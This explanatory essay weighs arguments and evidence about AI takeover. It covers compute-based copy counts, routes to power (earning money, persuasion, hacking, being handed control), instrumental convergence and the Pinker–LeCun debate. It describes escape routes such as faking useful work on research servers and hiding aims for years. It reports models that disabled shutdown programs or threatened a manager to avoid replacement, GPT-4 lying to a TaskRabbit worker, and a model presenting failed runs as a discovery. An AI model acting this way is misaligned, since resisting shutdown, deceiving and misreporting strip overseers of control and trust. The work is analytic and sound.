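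Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for essential physical work, as human rulers have always depended on those who grow their food. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction, and the expected death toll would be about half of all people. He attributes most of the extinction risk to later industrial growth that makes the planet uninhabitable, rather than to the takeover itself. He notes that in the meantime, sparing people might help the AI keep human allies.

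An AI that needed people to keep it running would not need all of them. If it needed fifty million workers, they would be about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers would depend on others for food, medicine and childcare, so more people would be of practical value to the AI, but the total could still be a small minority of the people now alive.

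## How these advantages could become power over people

Even if an AI could keep itself running with fifty million human workers, it would still need some way to make them work for it. Advantages such as energy, knowledge and durability don't by themselves give whoever has them power over those who lack them, contrary to the fourth premise of the popular argument. Chess programs, for example, have been better than every human player for about twenty years, but this hasn't given them power over people.

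### Advantages of the right kind

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the possible advantages into hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and adds the handicaps of human reasoning, such as overconfidence. A mind that thinks just 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. But Sotala treats intelligence as only one part of an agent's ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources.

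Most of the advantages come with conditions. Copying requires enough hardware to run the copies, and nearly all the non-hardware advantages require minds that are easy to modify. Today's models meet the second condition only partly. Developers can retrain a model, but nobody can rewrite one skill in its weights the way a programmer rewrites a line of code.

The philosopher John Danaher named the idea that machines would have decisive advantages over people the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". In an essay for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, he placed it within a larger argument that disaster is likely if something vastly more powerful than people has goals that conflict with theirs, and that advanced AI will probably fit that description. The thesis supports the claim about AI's power but not the claim about its goals. Danaher found even that support incomplete,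 because the advantages have to be "of the right kind". One of Sotala's examples, a new sense for perceiving patterns in computer code, might make a machine a superb programmer without giving it power over anyone.

Sotala also discusses Bach's 2010 argument that companies, churches and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to the power of organisations without changing its nature. Sotala replies that organisations can add people but can't make them think faster. They also become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them often divert them from their original goals. Identical copies of an AI with one shared goal might avoid both problems. If so, cooperation between copies is the advantage that matters most for power, and the popular argument leaves it out.

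### Enough copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. He supposes that the systems work together against people, and leaves why they would do so for later posts.

His calculation relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. He imagines the first AI that can do anything a person can do by working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that went into training could then run the model for

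10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 1,000 times the staff of Google. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky chose figures for a system that might arrive around 2036, and the figures for today's systems are smaller. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that a model like GPT-5 needs roughly 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. At 35 tokens per second, that is 3.5 trillion to 21 trillion operations per second.

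| | Karnofsky's assumption | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations per second to run | 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹² to 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| Copies that could run for a year | 300 million | 750,000 to 4.5 million |

The last figure is generous, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them. But if training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, they will reach 10³⁰ operations in about 2030, several years earlier than Karnofsky supposed.

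Training also uses only some of the world's chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used the supply of fast memory, the scarcest component, to estimate how many chips factories could make from 2025 to 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use the most capable models. Since the agents would work 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a model that needs less computing power, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

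No single developer would control all of these. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers' models. A company with a tenth of all AI computing could run roughly 3 to 17 million of the most capable agents, which is still more than the world's largest employer has employees.

How much human work such agents could do is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's day of work on software tasks, which reduces the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing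 OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000 people.

These estimates count only tasks that AI can already do, while Karnofsky's copies can do everything a remote worker can. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks and judged the results by the standards used for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented the failures as an important discovery.

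Newer models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a narrower test, whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and answers "almost". So AIs are reaching the large numbers in Karnofsky's argument before they reach human-level ability. A million copies that all mistake a faulty experiment for a discovery are much less useful than a million competent workers.

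The number of copies may also grow more slowly than he expects. He thinks the copies could do research that lets more of them run on the same chips. *Counting AGIs* points out that at most tens of thousands of human researchers have driven AI's progress so far, so even a modest number of equally good copies should speed it up a lot. But it warns that progress could plateau around the human level.

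### Earning money and hiring people

Copies that act for themselves need computers that nobody will switch off. Karnofsky imagines a "headquarters" where they could work undisturbed, and the most ordinary way to get one is to pay for it. On tasks it could do, GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for work that takes a software engineer an hour, while the engineer might cost $50 to $100. An AI that charged an engineer's rate and kept the difference could pay for its own servers.

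Today customers and AI companies keep the difference. To keep its earnings, an agent would need an account in someone's name. Karnofsky suggests it could recruit a human partner or pose as a customer, since renting servers doesn't usually require anyone to appear in person. It would then have to get past the identity checks banks use against fraud and money laundering, as criminals sometimes do.

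Abundant copies would also lower the price of their work. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that owners would keep adding copies until each earned only enough to pay for its hardware. The copies could still control great wealth as a group, but only if they pooled it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The work an escaped agent sold would therefore get cheaper every month.

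Even small sums can buy people's help. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, researchers had the model try to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that workers may not know who is employing them. It didn't show that GPT-4 could hire people unaided, because the researchers had carried out some of the steps themselves.

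Hiring people would give an AI real but limited power. Workers can quit, and many would if they learned what they were working for. A rich AI would have roughly as much influence as a rich company, which courts can fine and police can raid.

### Persuasion

Persuasion costs less than wages, and it can reach people who can't be hired. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on it so far, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade made much more difference than tailoring its arguments to the individual. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the most persuasive versions made more false claims.

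Sixteen points is a large effect for one conversation, but the participants had agreed to take part and were only rating their agreement with a statement, which is very different from handing over a password or betraying an employer. An AI that tried to persuade millions of people would also risk some of them reporting it.

Deception can get people to act without changing their opinions. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with senior colleagues, all of whom criminals had faked. The employee thought the instructions were legitimate, so the criminals needed only to look convincing and to target an organisation where people follow orders.

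Fakes have since become harder to spot. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults correctly identified 71% of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. Agents have also tried to impersonate people when no criminal was directing them. During an outside company's safety test in October 2026, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and posed as its staff, though they got no private data.

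A company can defend itself against this kind of fraud fairly cheaply by requiring a second person to approve large payments, or by having staff call back on a known number. These procedures work however convincing the fake is, as long as people follow them even when they are in a hurry.

### Breaking into computers

Of the four routes, breaking into computers has changed most in 2026. In April a model first took over a small, weakly defended test network belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published in December, describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never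 succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than intended. The network also had no active defenders, whereas a real company's security staff might notice an intruder and cut off the affected machines. The tests therefore show that these models can defeat good fixed defences, but not how they would do against people trying to stop them.

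Real attacks have so far been less sophisticated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and it thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and attackers with access to the strongest models might do worse.

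An intruder who controls machines can gain power over people by stealing money, threatening to publish secrets or shutting down a service that people need. Victims can often disconnect the machines and restore a backup. For an AI, the most useful thing to gain might be computing power of its own. In 2012 Sotala estimated that a digital mind with a botnet, a network of hacked home computers, might run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed a botnet of about 350,000 machines, each a hundred times as fast as those of the time. Today's large models don't suit such a network, because their weights fill the fast memory of a whole server and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Such a model would need access to a data centre, where the owner might notice that expensive machines weren't doing useful work.

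Karnofsky answers that the copies could fake that useful work. This would be difficult on servers that answer customers, who would notice if the answers stopped, but easier on the computers a developer uses for research, where experiments often fail for innocent reasons. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

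### Being handed control

People have good reasons to give AI control, so it may never need to steal or deceive to get it. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Companies would let AI take part in important decisions, and governments might let it operate drones. If the systems had hidden aims, they could behave well for years while they gained power.

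People already use AI on a large scale at work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per employee per day. Epoch AI estimates that the models generated only about 1 million of these and processed the rest as input. Nobody outside the company knows how much useful work resulted.

An AI can be heavily used without having control, though. An agent that drafts a contract for a lawyer to sign has no power over the client. It gains some when the lawyer stops reading the drafts, and more when the firm dismisses the people who could have written them. Epoch AI took a small step of this kind when it dropped basic charts from its tests and began to automate them, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in one try. The change handed over no authority worth worrying about,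 but a bank might use the same reasoning to automate its loan decisions.

This kind of handover is usually reversible at first. The owner can withdraw an agent's permissions in minutes if staff still know how to do the work. If staff have gone several years without practice, withdrawing the permissions might mean closing the department. Butler's machines gained their power by becoming necessary in this way. It is the only route that doesn't require the AI to defeat anyone's defences.

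When people hand power to an AI, it belongs at first to whoever directs the AI, usually a company or a government. The power becomes the AI's own only if the system pursues aims that its owners didn't choose and can't correct. Customers who depend on the system might not notice this change for some time.

### Taking the advantages away one at a time

If the popular argument is right about which advantages matter, removing those advantages should close these routes. Suppose an AI keeps all its other abilities but has only enough electricity for one rack of 72 GPUs, or no access to robots, or only one running copy. The table gives a judgement of how each limit would affect each route.

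| What the AI loses | Earning and hiring | Persuasion | Breaking into computers | Being handed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful electricity | Small scale | Still works | Still works | Small scale |
| Expert knowledge | Mostly closed | Weaker | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
| Bodily strength | Still works | Still works | Still works | Still works, except for physical jobs |
| Durable hardware | Still works | Still works | Still works | Still works |
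| Speed | Still works | Still works | Weaker | Weaker |
| Copying | Small scale | One conversation at a time | One target at a time | A few posts at most |
| Co-ordination | Profits stay with owners | Scattered | Scattered | Copies may check each other |

AI systems that lost most of their electricity could still run many agents. Epoch AI estimated how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large model with published weights. Dividing its totals by the 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025 gives 10,000 to 125,000 tokens per second for each rack, depending on how much text the agents keep in context. At 35 tokens per second per agent, one rack could run about 300 to 3,600 agents. A few hundred agents working as expert hackers or fraudsters could do great harm, but they couldn't run an economy.

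Knowledge is the only advantage on the popular list that nearly every route to power requires. People would not hire an adviser that knew little, and the models in the persuasion experiments relied on offering plenty of information. But no single copy of the AI would need to know everything, because a thousand copies with one speciality each could divide the work as people do.

Physical strength and durable hardware make almost no difference at this stage, because an AI can follow all four routes from a rented server. The durability of its weights does matter early on, and that comes from copying them. Strength and durable hardware would matter more later. Karnofsky's scenarios end with AI systems that control weapons or factories, and an AI that had to fight for a site or maintain one without people would need capable machines, though it might instead persuade a government to provide soldiers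 and technicians.

Speed mostly affects how much time the defenders have. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people, and they could finish a week's planning in under four hours. If an organisation's managers met only once a week, a break-in might be over before they had discussed it. If the same copies ran at human speed, that planning would take a week, and the managers would have time to meet.

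Without copying, the AI would resemble a brilliant individual. It might commit a major fraud, but it could hold only one job, and its owner could stop it by shutting down one machine. Without co-ordination, millions of copies would still hold important positions, but a copy reviewing another's code might report a hidden flaw, and rival companies' systems would compete. The total harm from misuse could stay high, but a takeover by the AI systems themselves would be much harder.

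It is uncertain how well copies would co-ordinate. Sotala suggests that they could be made without self-interest and would then avoid free-riding, in which people in large groups tend to leave the effort to others. Danaher wonders whether any highly intelligent machine might find some self-interest useful. The agents that proved Fermat's theorem relied on a shared map of the project and, unlike conspirators, did not need to hide what they were doing.

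### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against these fears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over decades. Much of their argument rests on the difference between capability and power. Even an extremely capable system gets power only when people connect it to something that matters, and people can decide how to do that. Safety therefore doesn't depend entirely on giving every system good aims. An organisation can give an agent only the permissions it needs, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

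Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided people, because human ability has always come largely from tools. The right comparison, they say, is between an AI acting alone and people who have AI of their own. They predict that AI won't be much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, because people resist such persuasion.

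They also point to steps that thinking can't speed up. After a method is invented, companies have to build products on it, and users have to change how they work. Factory owners had electric motors by the 1880s but saw large gains only about forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other areas where errors can kill, because new systems must first be shown to be reliable.

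A formula that Sotala uses for computers shows how much slow steps matter. If a fraction *f* of a job can go *n* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose 90% of the time on a project is spent thinking and 10% is spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. An AI that thinks 50 times faster would finish the project about 8.5 times sooner. Even an infinitely fast AI would finish it only 10 times sooner, because the waiting would remain. Waiting would also limit how quickly an AI could build weapons or chip factories.

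Finally, software companies can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automatic searches for such flaws have tended to favour defenders. If an attack costs $168 in a test, a company can check its own security by running the same attack for $168.

Karnofsky had already considered the point about defenders three years earlier. He accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new weapons. But he argues that it fails if the AI systems on both sides have more in common with each other than with the people they work for, because the defenders' AI might then help the attackers. This argument is only as strong as its assumption that the AI systems would co-ordinate. A weaker version doesn't need that assumption. Copies of a model share its blind spots, so a company that uses a model to look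 for intruders may overlook an intruder running on the same one.

The slow steps also protect people unevenly. They apply strongly to factories, drugs and robots, but hardly at all to a computer break-in or a faked video call, where nearly all the work is thinking and typing. Companies have also adopted AI faster than they adopted electric motors. Li and Bye note that the leading developers' revenues have grown about fivefold in a year, faster than at any previous company of their size. Their customers may still be checking what the AI produces, though.

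Limits on an AI system's permissions work only while someone pays to enforce them. A business that checks its AI less than its rivals do will have lower costs until something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this kind of worry by arguing that badly controlled AI is bad for business and that regulators can punish carelessness. That seems right for errors that customers notice quickly, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well for years, because each good year gives the business a reason to check it less.

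The sceptics have the better case on how quickly an AI could gain power by its own efforts, but their case is weaker where people hand power over. People do this by adopting AI, so slow adoption delays it without ruling it out. If AI takes forty years to spread through the economy, as electricity did, people will have much more time to learn how to supervise it, but they may still end up unable to do without it.

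### Stronger animals and conquered empires

People who believe that intelligence brings power often point to humans' control over other animals. Lions, bears and elephants are stronger than people, yet people hunt them, keep them in zoos and decide how much land they may live on. This is good evidence that power doesn't require physical strength.

The comparison with animals is weaker evidence that power requires only intelligence. Human beings had brains of about the modern size for more than 200,000 years before they built cities, and for most of that time they were a fairly uncommon species. They became powerful mainly because there were more of them and they learned more from each other. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. One member of their party survived because the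 Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but lacked the knowledge of local food that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations. On this reading, the comparison gives more reason to worry about AI copies that pool their knowledge than about one brilliant machine.

The animals' position also differed from ours in important ways. They did not build the first human beings, keep records of what humans did or have the ability to cut off their food. A better comparison might be one in which both sides can plan and bargain.

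Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that such conquests show how a small group with modest advantages can take over a large society. Steel, horses and guns helped Cortés, and smallpox killed a great many defenders. But the army that besieged the capital had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other local states that hated Aztec rule.

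The East India Company's victory at Plassey in Bengal in 1757 depended even more on local help. Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of roughly 50,000. Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops, and the company then made him ruler. Within a few decades the company controlled much of India with a largely Indian army. Smallpox played no part in this, and the company's weapons were not much better than its opponents'.

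These cases lend some support to Karnofsky's idea that AI systems could recruit human allies. The historical allies usually had sensible reasons of their own. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat an enemy, and Mir Jafar wanted a throne. A government losing a war might likewise accept an AI's help without intending to give it lasting power.

But people remember the conquests that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, weapons like those of Cortés and few local allies. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Cortés and Clive could also count on ships, recruits and money from a homeland that their opponents couldn't reach. An AI today has no such homeland, since its chips and electricity come from the people it would be trying to control. It would have to win over enough of them to keep its supplies coming, and do so before the others noticed.

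## How AI compares with other dangerous technologies and institutions

People have had to control dangerous technologies and institutions before, and some of these already have each advantage that the popular argument attributes to AI, often to a greater degree. That argument holds that an AI that tried to take power would be different in kind because nothing else combines so many advantages.

### One trait at a time

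Nuclear weapons show that the speed at which something releases energy can matter more than the amount. The Hiroshima bomb released about 17 million kilowatt-hours, which the data centre at New Carlisle would use in about 17 hours at full capacity. The bomb released that energy almost instantly above a city and killed tens of thousands of people that day. A data centre turns the same energy into calculations and waste heat, so the danger depends on what the calculations are used for.

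Pathogens copy themselves using the cells of whatever they infect, so they don't need factories or electricity. If cases double every three days, one infection becomes about a million in two months. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before health workers eradicated it, partly by finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. A virus can evolve, but it can't learn about a vaccination campaign and plan around it, as an AI agent might.

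Some technologies and institutions exceed AI in knowledge, strength or lifespan. Google says its search index takes up more than 100 million gigabytes, which is about 25,000 times the size of a model with two trillion weights. The largest excavators in German coal mines can move about 240,000 cubic metres of earth a day. The Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi operated independently for more than 1,400 years.

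| | Large energy supply | Fast copying | Strength | Broad knowledge | Pursues goals | Needs people's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for an instant | No | Destructive only | No | No | To build and launch them |
| Pathogens | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Industrial machines | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | To run and repair them |
| Search engines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | To maintain them and write the pages |
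| Companies and states | Yes | No | Yes, through machines | Yes, spread among members | Yes | At nearly every step |
| AI agents in 2026 | Yes | Yes, on spare chips | Few capable robots | Yes | Yes, for the length of a task | For chips, electricity and most physical work |

Companies and states are the most like AI. They have most of its advantages and pursue goals too, but they can't copy their members, and they need people to carry out their orders.

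Some writers think AI may be worth worrying about even if it isn't uniquely dangerous. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) treats it as one case of a recurring problem, since genetic engineering, nanotechnology and many other fields also give people more power to do damage. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods, but they also approvingly quote a statement that ranks the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

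Karnofsky comes closer to claiming that AI is uniquely dangerous. In a post on Cold Takes, he writes that civilisation has survived a great deal, but that he fears something that has people's basic abilities to plan and invent and could also outnumber them. He sees few candidates besides AI.

### Goals that lead to seeking power

The best-known argument for fearing a machine that pursues goals is that almost any goal gives it a reason to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have these tendencies unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't play if somebody switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it will try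 to get them, even by breaking into other machines and copying itself.

Omohundro also expects advanced systems to become more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would pay for trip after trip and end up where it began. A machine that could modify itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploited them, and would then pursue its goals more effectively.

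In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restated the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so an extremely intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final ones. These include surviving, keeping the same final goal, getting better at thinking, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

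Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an urge. He points out that people don't normally have a drive to file a tax return, but filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with other things they want. He is also less sure than Omohundro that agents will remove their inconsistencies, because an agent loses little by keeping an inconsistency it doesn't expect anyone to exploit.

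For an agent that can copy itself, keeping the same goal matters more than protecting any particular computer. It would therefore have more reason to prevent people from retraining all its copies than to prevent a power cut at one data centre.

Popular accounts tend to omit Bostrom's conditions for when an AI would seek more resources. Its goal has to extend into the future, and the extra resources have to be worth the effort and risk of getting them. An agent that can't use them, or has equally powerful rivals, may do better not to pursue them. But even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count if checking had no downside for it.

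The traits in the popular argument, such as electricity, knowledge, copies and robots, would all make it easier for an agent to seize power. A weak agent with a bad goal might do best by cooperating with people. Bostrom warns that it would turn on them as soon as it expected to do better without them, so its earlier good behaviour would be little evidence that its goal was good.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) objects that nobody has defined instrumental convergence clearly enough to get real predictions from it, and that even the best interpretation describes AI's behaviour poorly. The objection about definitions has some merit, because "almost any goal" means little until someone explains how to count goals, and developers don't choose goals at random. The argument for instrumental convergence is more useful when applied to a particular system, because people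 can then ask what that system is trying to do and what stands in its way.

### Pinker and LeCun's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks fears of AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares them to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day seize our cattle. He argues that people compete for dominance because they are products of natural selection, a competitive process, but that engineers design AI, so it need not have the same desires.

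Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, suggesting that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They point out that orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy.

Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He concludes that an intelligent machine need not be hostile, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine would automatically want to rule. Bostrom would add that the machine need not be kind either, and that it could have a reason to get people out of its way even if it had no wish to dominate anyone.

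The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this reply to LeCun in an online debate in 2019. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that there is a probability *p* that a person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and that the robot can disable this person at a cost of *c*. Its expected reward is then

1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone, and 1 − *c* if it disables the person.

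The robot does better by disabling the person whenever *c* is less than *p*. If its designers attached no cost to hurting people, *c* is zero, and even a tiny chance of a shutdown is enough.

LeCun answered that designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to leave out such a cost, and compared it to building a car without brakes. If *c* is large enough, the robot leaves the person alone, but it might lock the kitchen door instead if nobody had thought to attach a cost to that. LeCun thought designers could correct an objective when problems appeared. His example was Facebook, where he then worked, which had stopped trying to maximise clicks. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

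Facebook's experience supports both of them. People noticed the mistake and corrected it, but only after the system had affected a great many users. The software did not resist correction, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom worry about systems that would.

Pinker also objects that stories in which an AI turns everyone into paperclips assume an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what people meant by their request. He was right that capable systems would learn to interpret requests sensibly, as today's models usually do. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it, just as a successful fraudster often understands very well what the victim wants.

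In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker stands by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. Two months later he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI that has seemed safe kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write that scenario, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

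Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Pinker is about how capable AI can become. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander points out that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last, and that models that got better at one skill usually got better at others. He sees no compelling reason to expect progress to stop around the human level. Developments since 2018 favour Alexander's view, because in that year Pinker thought artificial general intelligence was barely a coherent idea and knew of no projects to build it. But a more capable machine could have either good or bad goals, so how capable AI becomes doesn't settle whether it would seek power.

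LeCun is confident that people will stay in charge of AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants and says "we will still be their boss". His confidence is partly about machines that differ from today's. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are safe by design, unlike language models, whose safety depends on fine-tuning (extra training after the main training run).

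### What models have done in tests

Nobody can look up a language model's objective the way they could look up the coffee robot's. Developers train a model to predict text and then reward it for good answers and completed tasks, but they can't reliably tell from its weights what goals it has acquired. They learn about those goals mostly by watching what the model does.

In tests during 2025 and 2026, models from several developers sometimes acted against instructions. Some disabled a program that was about to shut them down, in certain cases after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Others, playing an assistant at a fictional company, threatened to reveal a manager's secret after learning that the manager planned to replace them. Clear instructions usually made this behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it.

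These results don't show that the models wanted to survive. Researchers often designed the situations to leave few good options, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A model that blocks a shutdown may be imitating stories about rogue machines or trying to finish its work. The second explanation would still fit the argument about power-seeking, since Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown for the same reason. But small changes in wording often change the behaviour a great deal, which we would not expect from a system with a fixed long-term goal.

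Experts disagree about how hard it will be to prevent dangerous goals in AI. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that developers will prevent this, partly because existing methods have an uninspiring record. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with very alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, had long warned about self-preservation and deception in AI, but Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio's latest research has made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

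### Organisations as superhuman agents

Russell and LeCun also discussed an idea Bach had raised in 2010, that companies and governments are already superhuman agents. Russell described fossil-fuel companies as machines for maximising profit that began planning for global warming five decades ago and outwitted everyone else. LeCun answered that people have long used laws to correct the aims of companies and governments. He admitted that these laws sometimes fail, but thought AI would be easier to correct because engineers can change its objective directly.

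The comparison with companies and states also has a limit, because they consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak secrets or leave. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The commanders declined, and the coup collapsed within three days. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and regulators thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. Bostrom, in the passage AI Impacts reprints, counts this lack of unity as a weakness of human groups, but it can also protect everyone outside them.

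People inside an institution can expose wrongdoing or refuse orders, but this protection often fails. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests. The employees who knew kept quiet for years, until outside researchers exposed the cheating. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other officers led them into the city.

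AI models can also refuse orders, because developers train them to turn down many harmful requests. A million copies that all refused would be a stronger check than a few officials who did. But anyone who could retrain the model could make every new copy stop refusing at once, which no government can do with its soldiers.

The people who make AI's chips and generate its electricity could also refuse, but they are less likely to do so than a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, because they rarely know what the machines are doing. A technician who repairs a power transformer can't see which programs run on its electricity.

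### People who use AI to dominate others

AI that can operate without the cooperation of human staff could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker endorses the mathematician Norbert Wiener's view that the danger comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". Zador and LeCun likewise write that even if armies of superintelligent robots fight a world war, they will remain under human command.

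Concern about rogue machines can help the people who own them. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for claiming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep everyone safe from it. People who accept that claim may be willing to give those leaders more power.

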